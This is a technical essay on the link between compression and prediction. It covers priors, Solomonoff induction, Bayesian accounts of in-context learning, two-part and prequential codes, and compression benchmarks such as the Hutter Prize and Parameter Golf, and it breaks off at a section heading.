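A prior helps most at the start of a file. Suppose an online service stores each user's record in a separate 200-byte file, and a dictionary of field names halves the storage by saving 100 bytes per file. If the service puts all the records into one large file, an ordinary Lempel–Ziv coder can copy the field names from the first record, so the dictionary saves only about 100 bytes in total. Zstandard's documentation says that dictionaries help mostly in the first few kilobytes.

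By the mixture bound, a coder whose prior gives the right model a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ uses at most 10 bits more than the right model would over the whole file. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 12.5 kilobytes. That difference could decide which coder does better on a short story, but over a gigabyte it comes to 0.0001 bits per byte. In the coin example, the better prior's total advantage grows from 2.3 bits after 256 tosses to about 8 after a million, while its advantage per toss falls from 0.009 bits to 0.000008.

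In a more complicated example from Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each sequence uses 16 symbols, and each symbol stands for a pair of hidden values that change independently, one with two possibilities and the other with eight. A Markov model that ignores this structure has to estimate 240 probabilities, while a model that treats the two values separately needs only 58. After 1,024 symbols, the general model's extra loss from not knowing the source was 0.124 bits per symbol, compared with 0.038 for the exact Bayesian predictor with the right structure and 0.040 for an eight-layer transformer trained on such sequences. As the sequence grows, the extra loss of both exact predictors approaches zero, so the gap between them does too.

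Something similar happens with real text when the learning coder is good enough. In Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, Bellard's initially untrained transformer compressed slightly better than the pretrained one, with the size of the pretrained model's weights counted in its result.

gzip does not catch up in this way, even over a whole gigabyte of Wikipedia. The mixture bound applies only to models that have some weight in the prior, and more data can't help a coder learn something that its format excludes.

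### When the prior is wrong

A strong prior is costly on data it does not fit. Besides Chinchilla, Delétang and colleagues tested three small transformers that they had trained only on Wikipedia text. The table shows raw compression rates on text, images, speech and random bytes, all in 2,048-byte pieces:

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 194.0% | 146.6% | 195.5% |
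| Transformer, 800,000 parameters | 21.7% | 185.1% | 131.1% | 200.1% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |
| gzip | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% | 100.1% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |

Of the three small transformers, the largest compressed text best and everything else worst. It expanded images to 215.8% of their original size, using 17.3 bits per byte, equivalent to an average probability of about one in 157,000. Giving all 256 byte values equal probability would have taken 8 bits per byte. gzip avoids such large expansion because DEFLATE lets it store a block unchanged.

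Chinchilla was also trained mainly on text, but it adapted within each piece and expanded random bytes by less than 1%. Since Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' small transformers did not adapt this way, Genewein and colleagues conclude that the ability must appear somewhere between 20 million and about a billion parameters. They add that the range and amount of training data, which also differed between the two studies, may matter too.

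A prior that gives the right model too little weight causes a limited loss, because the coder can correct the weight as it reads. If the prior leaves out the right model altogether, the loss can continue forever. Feder and Urbanke tested this with transformers trained on sequences drawn from 64 labels, each representing a position on an 8-by-8 grid. The row and column changed independently. For the test, they shuffled the labels, so the rows and columns of the original layout were no longer independent.

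Even the best predictor that treats them as independent has a permanent extra loss, which the researchers calculated from the entropies of the test source. In one setting, they predicted 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian calculation had an extra loss of 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. An ordinary Markov model with separate counts for each of the 64 labels would start worse but eventually have no extra loss.

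A model can predict rare data poorly even if its training distribution includes it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that if a trained model's total log loss, averaged over sources, is within η bits of the ideal mixture's, then its excess prediction error is at most proportional to η on average. For a single source with prior weight w, the excess error can be proportional to η/w.

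The proof uses an opening that almost never occurs in the training distribution. Suppose its probability is one in a million, and the model replaces the 10,000 predictions that follow it with coin tosses. This raises the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, because the model so rarely sees the opening. But if a source always begins with this opening, all 10,000 predictions are affected every time.

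Li and Teng constructed this example as a worst case, and trained models need not fail so badly. Still, it shows that a good average log loss guarantees little about rare kinds of data. They also show that the guarantee improves if the training data contains more of the sources that matter in use, which supports adding examples of important but rare tasks.

### Mixing as insurance

A mixture protects a coder against a wrong prior. The mixture bound guarantees that an equal mixture of two coders needs at most one bit more for the whole file than the better coder alone. Compressing the file with both coders, keeping the shorter output and adding one bit to identify the coder gives nearly the same result. With gzip as the second coder, Delétang and colleagues' small transformers would have compressed the images to about 69% of their original size or less, instead of doubling it. Both coders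 have to run during compression, but only the chosen one is needed for decompression.

A coder can protect against random data with even less overhead. It can give a weight of 1/1,024 to the model in which all bytes are equally likely, and the rest to a language model. Apart from rounding, no file can then grow by more than ten bits. Files that suit the language model take at most 0.0014 extra bits each, compared with using the language model alone. If the coder processes each 2,048-byte piece separately, the data expands by at most 0.06%.

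Mixing two models this way protects against the worst case but doesn't improve the predictions. If neither model has learned anything about images, the mixture can't compress them.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that takes mixing to its limit by including every predictor that a computer program can express. A predictor q whose program is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)). The programs form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the weights add up to at most one. The probability of a string x is

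S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x)

As with any mixture, S(x) is at least as large as each of its terms. This is the dominance inequality, and in bits it reads

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

If a 100-kilobyte program can compute gzip's implied distribution, then Solomonoff's predictor gives any file a code length at most 100 kilobytes longer than gzip's ideal code length. For a one-gigabyte file, that difference is at most 0.01% of the file's size. The same bound holds for any other compressor, including PAQ and language models, with the length of its program in place of the 100 kilobytes.

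The program can also produce one particular file and nothing else. The length of the shortest such program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). It is tiny for a million digits of π because a short program can calculate them. Solomonoff's code length for a file is at most about K(x) bits.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors* that if an N-bit program generates an endless stream of bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of mistakes and then predicts the rest perfectly. Each time it favours the wrong bit, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight fail at that bit and drop out. The total weight starts at no more than one and can't fall below 2⁻ᴺ, the weight of the true program, so the predictor makes at most N mistakes.

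No computer can run this predictor. Running it would require knowing which programs eventually produce the data, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. A short proof shows that Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed either. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every string. With a few more lines, it could search for the first string with a complexity above one million bits and print it. If the whole program took 100,000 bits, it would be a 100,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is impossible.

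A program can run all programs up to a given length for a limited number of steps and add up the weights of those that produce the data. Raising both limits brings the sum closer to Solomonoff's value, but no program can calculate how much is still missing.

The guarantee also fails for every predictor that a computer can run. For any such predictor of bits, another program can always output the bit the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol, even though the program generating the data is only slightly longer than the predictor. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg (2018) concluded that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor.

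### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on the machine, or programming language, that runs the programs. One general-purpose machine can run another's programs through a translator, so a file's complexity on the two machines differs by at most the length of the translator. A 100-kilobyte translator makes almost no difference for a gigabyte file, but it is a hundred times the size of a one-kilobyte email. A very short program could print *Emma* on a machine with the novel's text built in, so choosing that machine amounts to giving the compressor a dictionary.

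Grau-Moya and colleagues generalize this connection. Weighting a program of length ℓ by 2⁻ℓ is equivalent to choosing its bits by coin tosses. They prove that nearly any other computable way of choosing the bits at random has the same effect as coin tosses on a different universal machine, provided it gives every finite string of bits a nonzero probability. One can therefore favour programs that produce interesting data and keep the theoretical guarantees, although the constants change. Solomonoff's theory still needs a prior, in the form of a machine, and the choice of machine is unimportant only for long files.

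The researchers used this freedom to train neural networks on the output of random programs. Their programming language had seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and produced up to 256 symbols. A better way of choosing instructions raised the share of interesting programs 137-fold.

Larger networks predicted the output better, and all of them had a lower loss than a rough upper limit for Solomonoff's predictor. The training also helped on other kinds of data, but transformers improved only slightly on a set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks imitate Solomonoff's predictor. They suggest that the adaptability of large language models may be a sign that these models roughly approximate it, and that training on text written by people has the advantage of reflecting the tasks people care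 about.

### In-context learning as updating

If training gives a language model a prior, in-context learning might update that prior by Bayes' rule, reweighting the sources as a mixture coder reweights its models. A language model doesn't store a list of these weights, but it could still predict as if it did. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes this view, in which a model learns a set of concepts in training and the prompt determines how much weight each one gets.

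In theory, a perfectly trained model must behave this way on data from its training distribution, because the Bayesian mixture has the lowest possible log loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a real model's error into two parts. One is the gap between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor. The other is the ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the context grows and doesn't depend on the model.

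Networks trained on artificial data can come very close to ideal predictions. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences from random context trees, the largest transformer's predictions were almost identical to those of context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian solution for such data. Feder and Urbanke's largest models came within 0.01 bits per symbol of the ideal on harder sources.

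The researchers also found that a transformer makes the same mistakes as the ideal predictor. They tested it on sequences whose source changed partway through, which never happened in training. The ideal predictor, an exact Bayesian calculation with the training prior, keeps counting symbols from before the change as evidence. When both parts of the source changed, the theoretical extra loss at the end of the sequence was 0.345 bits per symbol, and the transformer's was 0.350.

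The evidence is more mixed for models trained on ordinary text. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that every Bayesian predictor of coin tosses must pass. After 50 tosses, a model gives a probability of heads for the next one. The researchers then sample further tosses from the model's own predictions. These tosses contain no new information, so the probability of heads should stay the same on average.

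Most of the models Falck and colleagues tested passed with 25 invented tosses, but some clearly failed with 100. GPT-4 failed in some cases even with 25. The models also differed from Bayesian predictors in how quickly their uncertainty fell as they received more data. The newest model tested dates from 2023, and the data were deliberately simple and artificial. The results still show that in-context learning is not exactly Bayesian in these models.

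In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the deviations to the prior. All the open models they tested started out biased toward heads. Models without instruction training usually gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing a model just three tosses improved its predictions considerably, but some error remained even after 100.

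The updates fitted Bayes' rule well if older tosses counted for less than recent ones. Discounting older tosses would be a mistake for a coin with a fixed bias, but it makes sense under a prior in which sources can change. Ordinary documents change topic and style, so a model could plausibly learn such a prior from them.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured the deviations in bits. A Bayesian predictor of coin tosses ignores their order, while a language model's predictions change if someone rearranges them. The researchers show that this sensitivity adds to the average log loss by a definite amount, which can be small. After 256 examples, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, mixed with 1% of equal probabilities for safety, had the following extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor:

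| Data | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

These losses would hardly affect the size of a compressed file. But after 256 tosses, not knowing a coin's bias adds only about 0.003 bits per toss to the Bayesian predictor's loss, so the models' additional loss is four to seven times as large. The gap was wider on a harder task. When the 7-billion-parameter model continued a list of number pairs with a noisy linear relationship, its extra loss was 0.39 bits per prediction after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100.

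Larger models do not always follow Bayes' rule more closely. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models one coin toss per turn and asked them to predict the next. Their answers generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Part of this overconfidence may come from asking models to predict the next toss. If a coin favours heads, the best single guess is always heads, so a model trained to give good answers has a reason to put nearly all its probability on heads.

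*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a context on part of a transformer is mathematically equivalent to a small, structured change in its weights. This mechanism is compatible with the Bayesian account, which concerns only the resulting predictions, because a network could arrive at nearly the same probabilities through many different internal procedures.

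What a language model's prior contains depends on how training allocates the model's limited capacity. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, using a simplified model of language in which sentences combine grammar with facts, and a few facts occur far more often than the rest. Grammar occurs in every sentence, so learning it saves the most bits. In their analysis, the redundancy per sentence due to grammar falls in proportion to 1/N after N training sentences, while the redundancy due to facts falls more slowly.

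Their experiments with invented facts about people followed the same order. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, and larger ones also learned rarer ones. Below a certain frequency, a small model gave wrong answers even about facts it had seen many times. The study examined training and didn't test whether models update correctly in context, but it suggests that their priors are much better for common patterns than for rare facts.

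Users have little direct control over such a prior. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the training tasks also determine how much weight a model gives to its prior relative to the evidence in the prompt, and argues for an explicit way to adjust this. Prompts offer some control. Genewein and colleagues report that some prompt can make a task dominate an ideal predictor's predictions if the predictor's prior gives that task any weight, but no prompt can if the prior gives it none.

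Bayesian theory also doesn't guarantee how a network will behave outside its training distribution. Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers, trained on sequences of 256 symbols, matched context tree weighting at that length but failed on sequences of 1,024, where context tree weighting still works perfectly. Large language models often handle tasks that look new. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is because the training data is broad enough to cover such tasks after all, or because the networks' design helps them generalise beyond it.

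## Counting the size of the model

A decoder that contains the full text of *Emma* can restore the novel from an empty file. Its compression rate for that novel is 0%, but the text has only moved from the compressed file into the program. Greene raises this objection to raw compression rates, which leave out the size of the decoder. For gzip the omission hardly matters, because the zipped program is about 39 kilobytes. A language model's decoder includes the weights, which are often far larger than the file being compressed.

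### Two-part codes

A two-part code sends a description of the model first and then the data encoded with that model:

total length = bits for the model + ideal code length of the data under the model

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best model minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the model and the data encoded with it. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses give 520 heads. A model with a bias of 52% encodes them in 998.8 bits, 1.2 fewer than a fair-coin model. But the receiver also needs the bias, and stating one of the 1,001 possible numbers of heads takes about 10 bits, so the fair-coin model gives the shorter description. With 600 heads, the biased model saves 29 bits, which is more than it takes to state the bias, so the biased model is better.

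The description of the model can be approximate. A thousand tosses determine a coin's bias only to within a few percentage points, so describing the bias with about 5 bits would work nearly as well as using 10. The extra bits would lengthen the model's description without noticeably shortening the encoded tosses.

Counting the model also keeps the comparison fair when the weights contain memorised text, because any stored passages are part of the total. One of the small transformers that Delétang and colleagues tested on a gigabyte of Wikipedia had been trained on the first tenth of that file. Its 3.2 million parameters take up 6.4 MB, and including them raises its compression rate from 17.0% to an adjusted rate of 17.7%, which is still better than LZMA2's 23.0%.

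### Break-even file sizes

The weights are a fixed cost, so a large enough file can always make up for them if the model compresses better than its rival. Let M be the size of the model, N the size of the file, and r the compression rate of each method. The model gives a smaller total when

M + r(model) × N < r(gzip) × N

which means that N must be larger than

M ÷ (r(gzip) − r(model))

Delétang and colleagues count two bytes per parameter, so Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 GB. Its rate on Wikipedia text is 8.3%, compared with 32.3% for gzip, and 140 ÷ 0.24 is 583. The model therefore saves space only on more than about 580 GB of similar text. The same calculation for the smaller versions of Chinchilla, and for LZMA2 as the rival, gives these results:

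| Model | Weights | Adjusted rate on 1 GB | Break-even with gzip | Break-even with LZMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 211% | 10 GB | 17 GB |
| Chinchilla 7B | 14 GB | 1,410% | 63 GB | 109 GB |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 14,008% | 583 GB | 952 GB |

Delétang and colleagues write that large pretrained models need terabytes of data to reach useful adjusted rates, but by their own figures the smallest of the three models needs less. Running a conventional compressor on the weights doesn't help much. On a transformer with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced the weights to 92.2% of their original size and LZMA2 to 89.1%.

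Greene's example is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters stored in one byte each. For the 1 MB file of news articles from 2026, the two-part length is 4,801 bits per byte, or 600 times the size of the original. Excluding the weights, the model needs 0.8024 bits per byte and Zstandard needs 2.4707. The model therefore saves 1.6683 bits, or 0.2085 bytes, for each byte of text. At that rate, the savings equal the size of the weights after 2.88 GB of text (600 MB ÷ 0.2085), which matches Greene's published figure.

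That figure assumes both rates stay the same for gigabytes of news. Zstandard can find more repeats in a larger file if its window is long enough, which would raise the break-even size. The number of bytes per weight matters even more. At two bytes per weight, as in the Chinchilla calculation, the break-even size doubles to 5.8 GB.

### Why each amount of data has a best model size

A larger model predicts better but takes more bits to describe. If each parameter takes two bytes, adding one reduces the combined size of the model and the encoded data only if it shortens the data by more than 16 bits, which few parameters can do on a short file.

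Delétang and colleagues measured this trade-off with transformers of different sizes, trained on 100 MB of Wikipedia and tested on 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB. For each amount of data, the adjusted rate improved with model size up to a point and then got worse. The best model was larger when there was more data to compress.

The figures for their small transformers show why. Going from 800,000 to 3.2 million parameters adds 4.8 MB of weights and lowers the raw rate on Wikipedia from 21.7% to 17.0%. On a gigabyte, that saves 47 MB, about ten times the size of the added weights. If the rates stayed the same on smaller datasets, the larger model would save 4.7 MB on 100 MB, roughly canceling the added weights, and less than half a megabyte on 10 MB.

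The same happens with much larger models. At the rates for Wikipedia text, LZMA2 gives the smallest total of these four methods for up to 17 GB of data, Chinchilla 1B from there to about 1.1 TB, and Chinchilla 7B up to about 6.6 TB. Chinchilla 70B gives the smallest total only above that size.

Log loss on a test set keeps falling as models grow, if they have enough training data, so developers who look only at log loss see no such turning point. They also use a model on far more text than any single test file contains.

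### Prequential coding: sending the lessons instead of the weights

A sender can avoid transmitting the weights by letting the receiver train the same model. This is called a prequential code, short for "predictive sequential". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen. With a neural network, it works as follows:

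1. Sender and receiver start with the same training program and the same random seed, so their untrained networks have identical weights.
2. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the untrained network's predictions. This takes many bits, because the network knows nothing yet.
3. The receiver decodes that piece. Both sides then train their networks on it in exactly the same way.
4. The sender encodes the next piece with the updated network, and the process repeats until the end of the file.

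If Pₜ is the network after training on the first t pieces, the total length is

−log₂ P₀(x₁) − log₂ P₁(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ Pₙ₋₁(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) + length of the program

The code length is the area under the training loss curve plus the size of a program, perhaps a few hundred kilobytes. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a network with ten times as many weights still gives a shorter code if it learns faster.

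Each piece of data counts only once, just before the network trains on it. Memorising a passage therefore saves no bits unless the passage appears again. Programmers can retrain the network on earlier data as often as they like, because the receiver has that data too.

The KT estimator and PAQ already work this way, with counts or mixer weights in place of a full network. They also share the disadvantage that decompression takes about as long as compression. With a neural network, the receiver must also reproduce the training calculations exactly, or its weights will diverge from the sender's.

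### The experiments of Blier and Ollivier

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared two-part and prequential codes on image classification. In their set-up, the receiver already has the images and the sender transmits only the labels. They used the 60,000 training images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). If all ten labels are equally likely, each takes 3.32 bits, for a total of 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10. A model is useful only if it brings the total below these figures.

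| Code | MNIST, kilobits | MNIST, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, few adjustable numbers | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
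| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures come from networks in earlier studies and cover only the weights, so the true totals are higher. In the version with few adjustable numbers, the sender and receiver generate the same random directions from a shared seed, and training can change the weights only along those directions. The sender then transmits 290 numbers for MNIST or 2,900 for CIFAR-10. A variational code describes each weight only as precisely as the predictions require, and training directly minimises the total code length.

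Prequential coding produced the shortest codes on both datasets, and its networks were also the most accurate or tied for most accurate. It needed 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, including everything the networks had to learn. The variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier because that method is designed to make the code short, yet it produced codes two to five times longer than prequential coding did. They could not say how much of the extra length came from poor optimisation and how much from the restricted way the method describes weights.

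An ordinary two-part code does so badly here because it uses bits to specify one of a huge number of weight settings that would give nearly the same predictions. A prequential code doesn't need to send the weights, because the receiver gets the same ones by running its own copy of the training program.

Classical theory did not predict such a large gap. In that theory, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have a redundancy of about (d/2) log₂ n bits, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. For 13 million parameters and 50,000 labels, that is about 100 million bits, whereas the measured total was 45,300 bits. The formula depends on strong assumptions, including that the data really come from a model in the class, and Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of them.

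The researchers also considered random labels. A large network can learn to reproduce these perfectly on its training set, so its accuracy there makes it appear to have learned something. Code length avoids this problem, because no method can be expected to save more than a few bits on random labels, whatever the network. This follows from the same counting argument that shows no compressor can shorten every file. When Blier and Ollivier trained a variational model on such labels, its code length settled at the length obtained by giving every label equal probability, and the weights retained no information.

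Prequential codes compress poorly at first. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than chance after about 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 before the savings made up for its early mistakes. Switching between several models, starting with a simple one, reduces this loss. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so the researchers retrained only at chosen points and encoded the labels between those points as a block.

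### How much of the code describes the model

A prequential code never lists the weights, but the receiver ends up with them. Blier and Ollivier suggest measuring the information in the weights as the prequential length minus the number of bits the final model would need to encode the same data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference geometrically as the area under the loss curve that lies above the final loss.

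Suppose a model with 140 GB of weights trains once on 5 TB of text. Its loss averages 0.60 bits per byte over the whole run, and the finished model would encode the text at 0.55 bits per byte. The prequential code takes 375 GB and the finished model's code takes 344 GB. The difference, 31 GB, is the estimate for the model, and it is less than a quarter of the size of the weights. A two-part code with the weights stored in full would take 484 GB.

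*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction, which is convenient because developers already have the loss curve from training. The paper warns that the estimate is not rigorous. The subtraction relies on a rule about the shortest programs, but a training run gives only one code, which may be much longer than the shortest.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra length of the prequential code is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. This description length depends on the training method, because it is measured against the distribution of weights that the method tends to produce from the given inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that anyone could store the example model's weights in an ordinary 31 GB file.

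### The Large Text Compression Benchmark and NNCP

Programmers have competed for twenty years under rules that count the decoder. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9, a gigabyte of Wikipedia from 2006, plus the size of the zipped decompressor. There is no prize and no limit on computing time. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* also blocks some less obvious ways to supply information without counting it. The decompressor must work without a network connection, renaming the compressed file must not change the result, and any settings the user must enter count towards the total. Entrants may tune a program to enwik9 so closely that it fails on every other file.

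These were some of the totals in March 2026:

| Rank | Program | Compressed file, bytes | Decompressor, bytes | Total, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NNCP v3.2 | 106,632,363 | 628,955 | 107,261,318 |
| 2 | cmix v21 | 107,963,380 | 281,387 | 108,244,767 |
| 3 | fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | included | 110,351,665 |
| 80 | xz | 197,331,816 | 36,752 | 197,368,568 |
| 161 | gzip | 322,591,995 | 38,801 | 322,630,796 |

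NNCP, Fabrice Bellard's experimental compressor, is an example of prequential coding. It starts with an untrained transformer and trains it on the file during both compression and decompression. Version 3 has 199 million parameters. Sending them at two bytes each would take 398 MB, more than gzip's entire output for enwik9, but the decompressor needs only the program that trains them. NNCP takes almost three days on a graphics processor to restore enwik9, while gzip takes 17 seconds.

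On the first 100 MB of the same text, cmix produces a smaller file than NNCP, 14.6 MB against 14.9 MB. This may be because cmix starts with contexts that programmers chose, while NNCP has to learn its own. The full gigabyte gives NNCP more text on which to use what it has learned. NNCP averages 1.19 bits per byte on the first 100 MB. If that part takes up about as much space when NNCP compresses the full gigabyte, the remaining 900 MB average only 0.82 bits per byte.

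### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize offers money for compressing the same gigabyte, but limits computing resources. Entries must be reasonably fast on old hardware, use limited memory and disk space, and run without graphics processors (Fraser, 2026, *The Hutter Prize*). The limits are 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on the test machine. The two leading programs in Mahoney's table can't compete because NNCP needs a graphics processor and cmix exceeds both limits.

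The Hutter Prize also counts the size of the compressor, which a receiver wouldn't need. According to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is 110,793,128 bytes, set in September 2024 by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll with fx2-cmix, a leaner program related to cmix. They improved on Orav's previous record by 1.59% and received €7,950, at €5,000 per percent. To win anything, a new entry must be at least 1% smaller than the record, or under 109,685,197 bytes.

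An entry may include pretrained weights, but they count toward its total size. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission that builds on fx2-cmix, contains a small network with 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights. Those weights are worth including only if they shorten the rest of the archive by more than 23,002 bytes.

This rule makes the score hard to cheat, but it also makes the models most people use uncompetitive. At one byte per parameter, even Qwen3-0.6B is more than five times the size of the winning archive before it encodes any text. A gigabyte is well below the break-even size for such models, so the competition favours programs that learn quickly from the file.

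### Parameter Golf

The blog post *Parameter Golf* describes a contest, started by OpenAI in March 2026, that capped the size of the model instead of adding it to the score. Each entry had to fit into 16,000,000 bytes and train in ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. The score was the log loss, in bits per byte, on a held-out part of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. After six weeks and about two thousand submissions, the best valid entry scored 1.0565, which is 14% lower.

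The fixed cap of 16 MB can hold 8 million weights at 16 bits each or 21 million at 6 bits, so contestants rounded most weights coarsely and adjusted the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. They also ran the same three layers three times in a row, which gave the network 17 processing steps from 11 stored layers. For a gigabyte of similar web text, the winning model's two-part length would be 16 MB for the model plus 132 MB for the text.

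The best entries combined this stored model with prequential coding. During the test, they scored each stretch of text and then trained on it before moving to the next. The organisers and contestants settled on four conditions while the contest was running. A prediction could depend only on earlier tokens, its probabilities had to add to one, scoring had to come before training, and each token could be scored only once. Without the first three, the score would no longer be the length of a file that a decoder could read.

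Several spectacular results broke these conditions. One program used statistics about recent tokens to give the model hints, but it decided whether to give a hint by looking at the token about to be predicted, which a real decoder would not have had yet.

Another group of entries reported scores between 0.8 and 1.0 by mixing the network with PPM, a classic compressor that counts bytes. To convert token probabilities into byte probabilities, they gave each byte of an n-byte token the nth root of the token's probability. Suppose four two-byte tokens start with different bytes and have a probability of 1/4 each. Each first byte then gets a probability of 1/2, the square root of 1/4, and the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Code lengths based on these probabilities violate the Kraft inequality, so no decodable file could be that short. When the conversion was done correctly, adding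 PPM gave no improvement over the network alone.

On the last day, entries with scores of 1.047 and 1.043 turned out to have been trained on most of the test set. A default setting in a widely copied script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data, in most cases without the contestants' knowledge. A full two-part score would have left less to gain from this mistake, because the bytes used to store memorised text would have counted toward the score. Under a cap, model size doesn't affect the score as long as the model fits into 16 MB, so the test text has to stay out of training.

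### When the weights should count

For one file sent to a stranger, the total should include everything the receiver needs and doesn't already have. Almost every computer can already open a gzip file, and even if the receiver had to download the program, it would add only about 39 kilobytes. Including a language model would make the total far larger for most single files. The break-even formula gives the right answer here if N is all the text the two people will ever exchange.

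If the sender and receiver already have the model, its size adds nothing to the number of bits needed for the next file. Bellard's *ts_zip* describes a compressor for this situation. The compressor uses a fixed language model with 169 million parameters at 8 bits each, or about 169 MB, which users install once. The model's calculations give the same result on different processors, so a file compressed on one machine can be opened on another. Someone who keeps an archive for decades can't rely on the model still being available, and should store a copy with the archive. The size of the weights then counts once for the whole archive.

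In a test of prediction rather than storage, counting the model's size is meant to stop the decoder from containing the answers. If the weights were final before anyone wrote the text, they can't contain it, so the compression rate without the model's size is a fair measure of prediction. Greene's news articles from 2026 meet this condition, except for any older passages they repeat. The enwik9 file doesn't, because it has been public since 2006.

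If the sender and receiver hold the same set of models, the sender needs only a few bits to identify the best one for a file. A few bits are enough only because the models existed before the sender looked at the file. A sender who trains a new model on the file has to transmit the weights, or enough information for the receiver to train the same model.

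## What log loss says about a model's ability

The compression rate on new text is a fair measure of how well a model predicts. Prediction and compression are provably equivalent, but whether better compressors are also better at tasks such as answering questions or writing working programs is an empirical question. Evidence from 2024 strongly suggested that they are, but figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show models with almost the same log loss and very different abilities.

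### Why good prediction might require ability

Some parts of a text are hard to predict without a model of whatever produced them. Suppose a document contains "4,817 × 263 =" followed by the answer, 1,266,871. A predictor that uses only digit frequencies needs about 3.3 bits for each of the seven digits, or 23 bits in total, while one that can multiply needs almost none. Memorising also saves bits on a calculation that has occurred before, but there are far too many possible calculations to memorise.

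Learning common patterns saves the most bits, so models tend to learn them first. Pan and colleagues, for example, found that models learn grammar before rare facts. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and stock phrases, it can lower its loss further only by learning something harder.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) connects log loss to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's writing from a person's. Suppose the judge knows the probabilities of both writers and reads a text by a person. Each token multiplies the odds that the author is human by p/q, where p is the token's probability under the human source and q is its probability under the model. On average, the logarithm of this factor is the divergence between the two sources, which equals the model's log loss minus the entropy of human text. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, the judge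 needs about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, because ln 100 is about 4.6. Halving the divergence doubles the number of tokens needed.

This calculation applies to human-written text. A model's log loss on that text doesn't determine how soon mistakes in the model's own writing would reveal that a model wrote it.

The argument also doesn't work for compressors in general. In Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' tests, the image format JPEG-XL compressed photographs better than small transformers did, but it can't recognise anything in a photograph. Most of the bits in a photograph describe fine texture and noise, so a program can reduce the number of bits considerably without identifying what the picture shows. The claim is more plausible within one kind of system, such as language models trained on a broad range of text.

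### A nearly straight line

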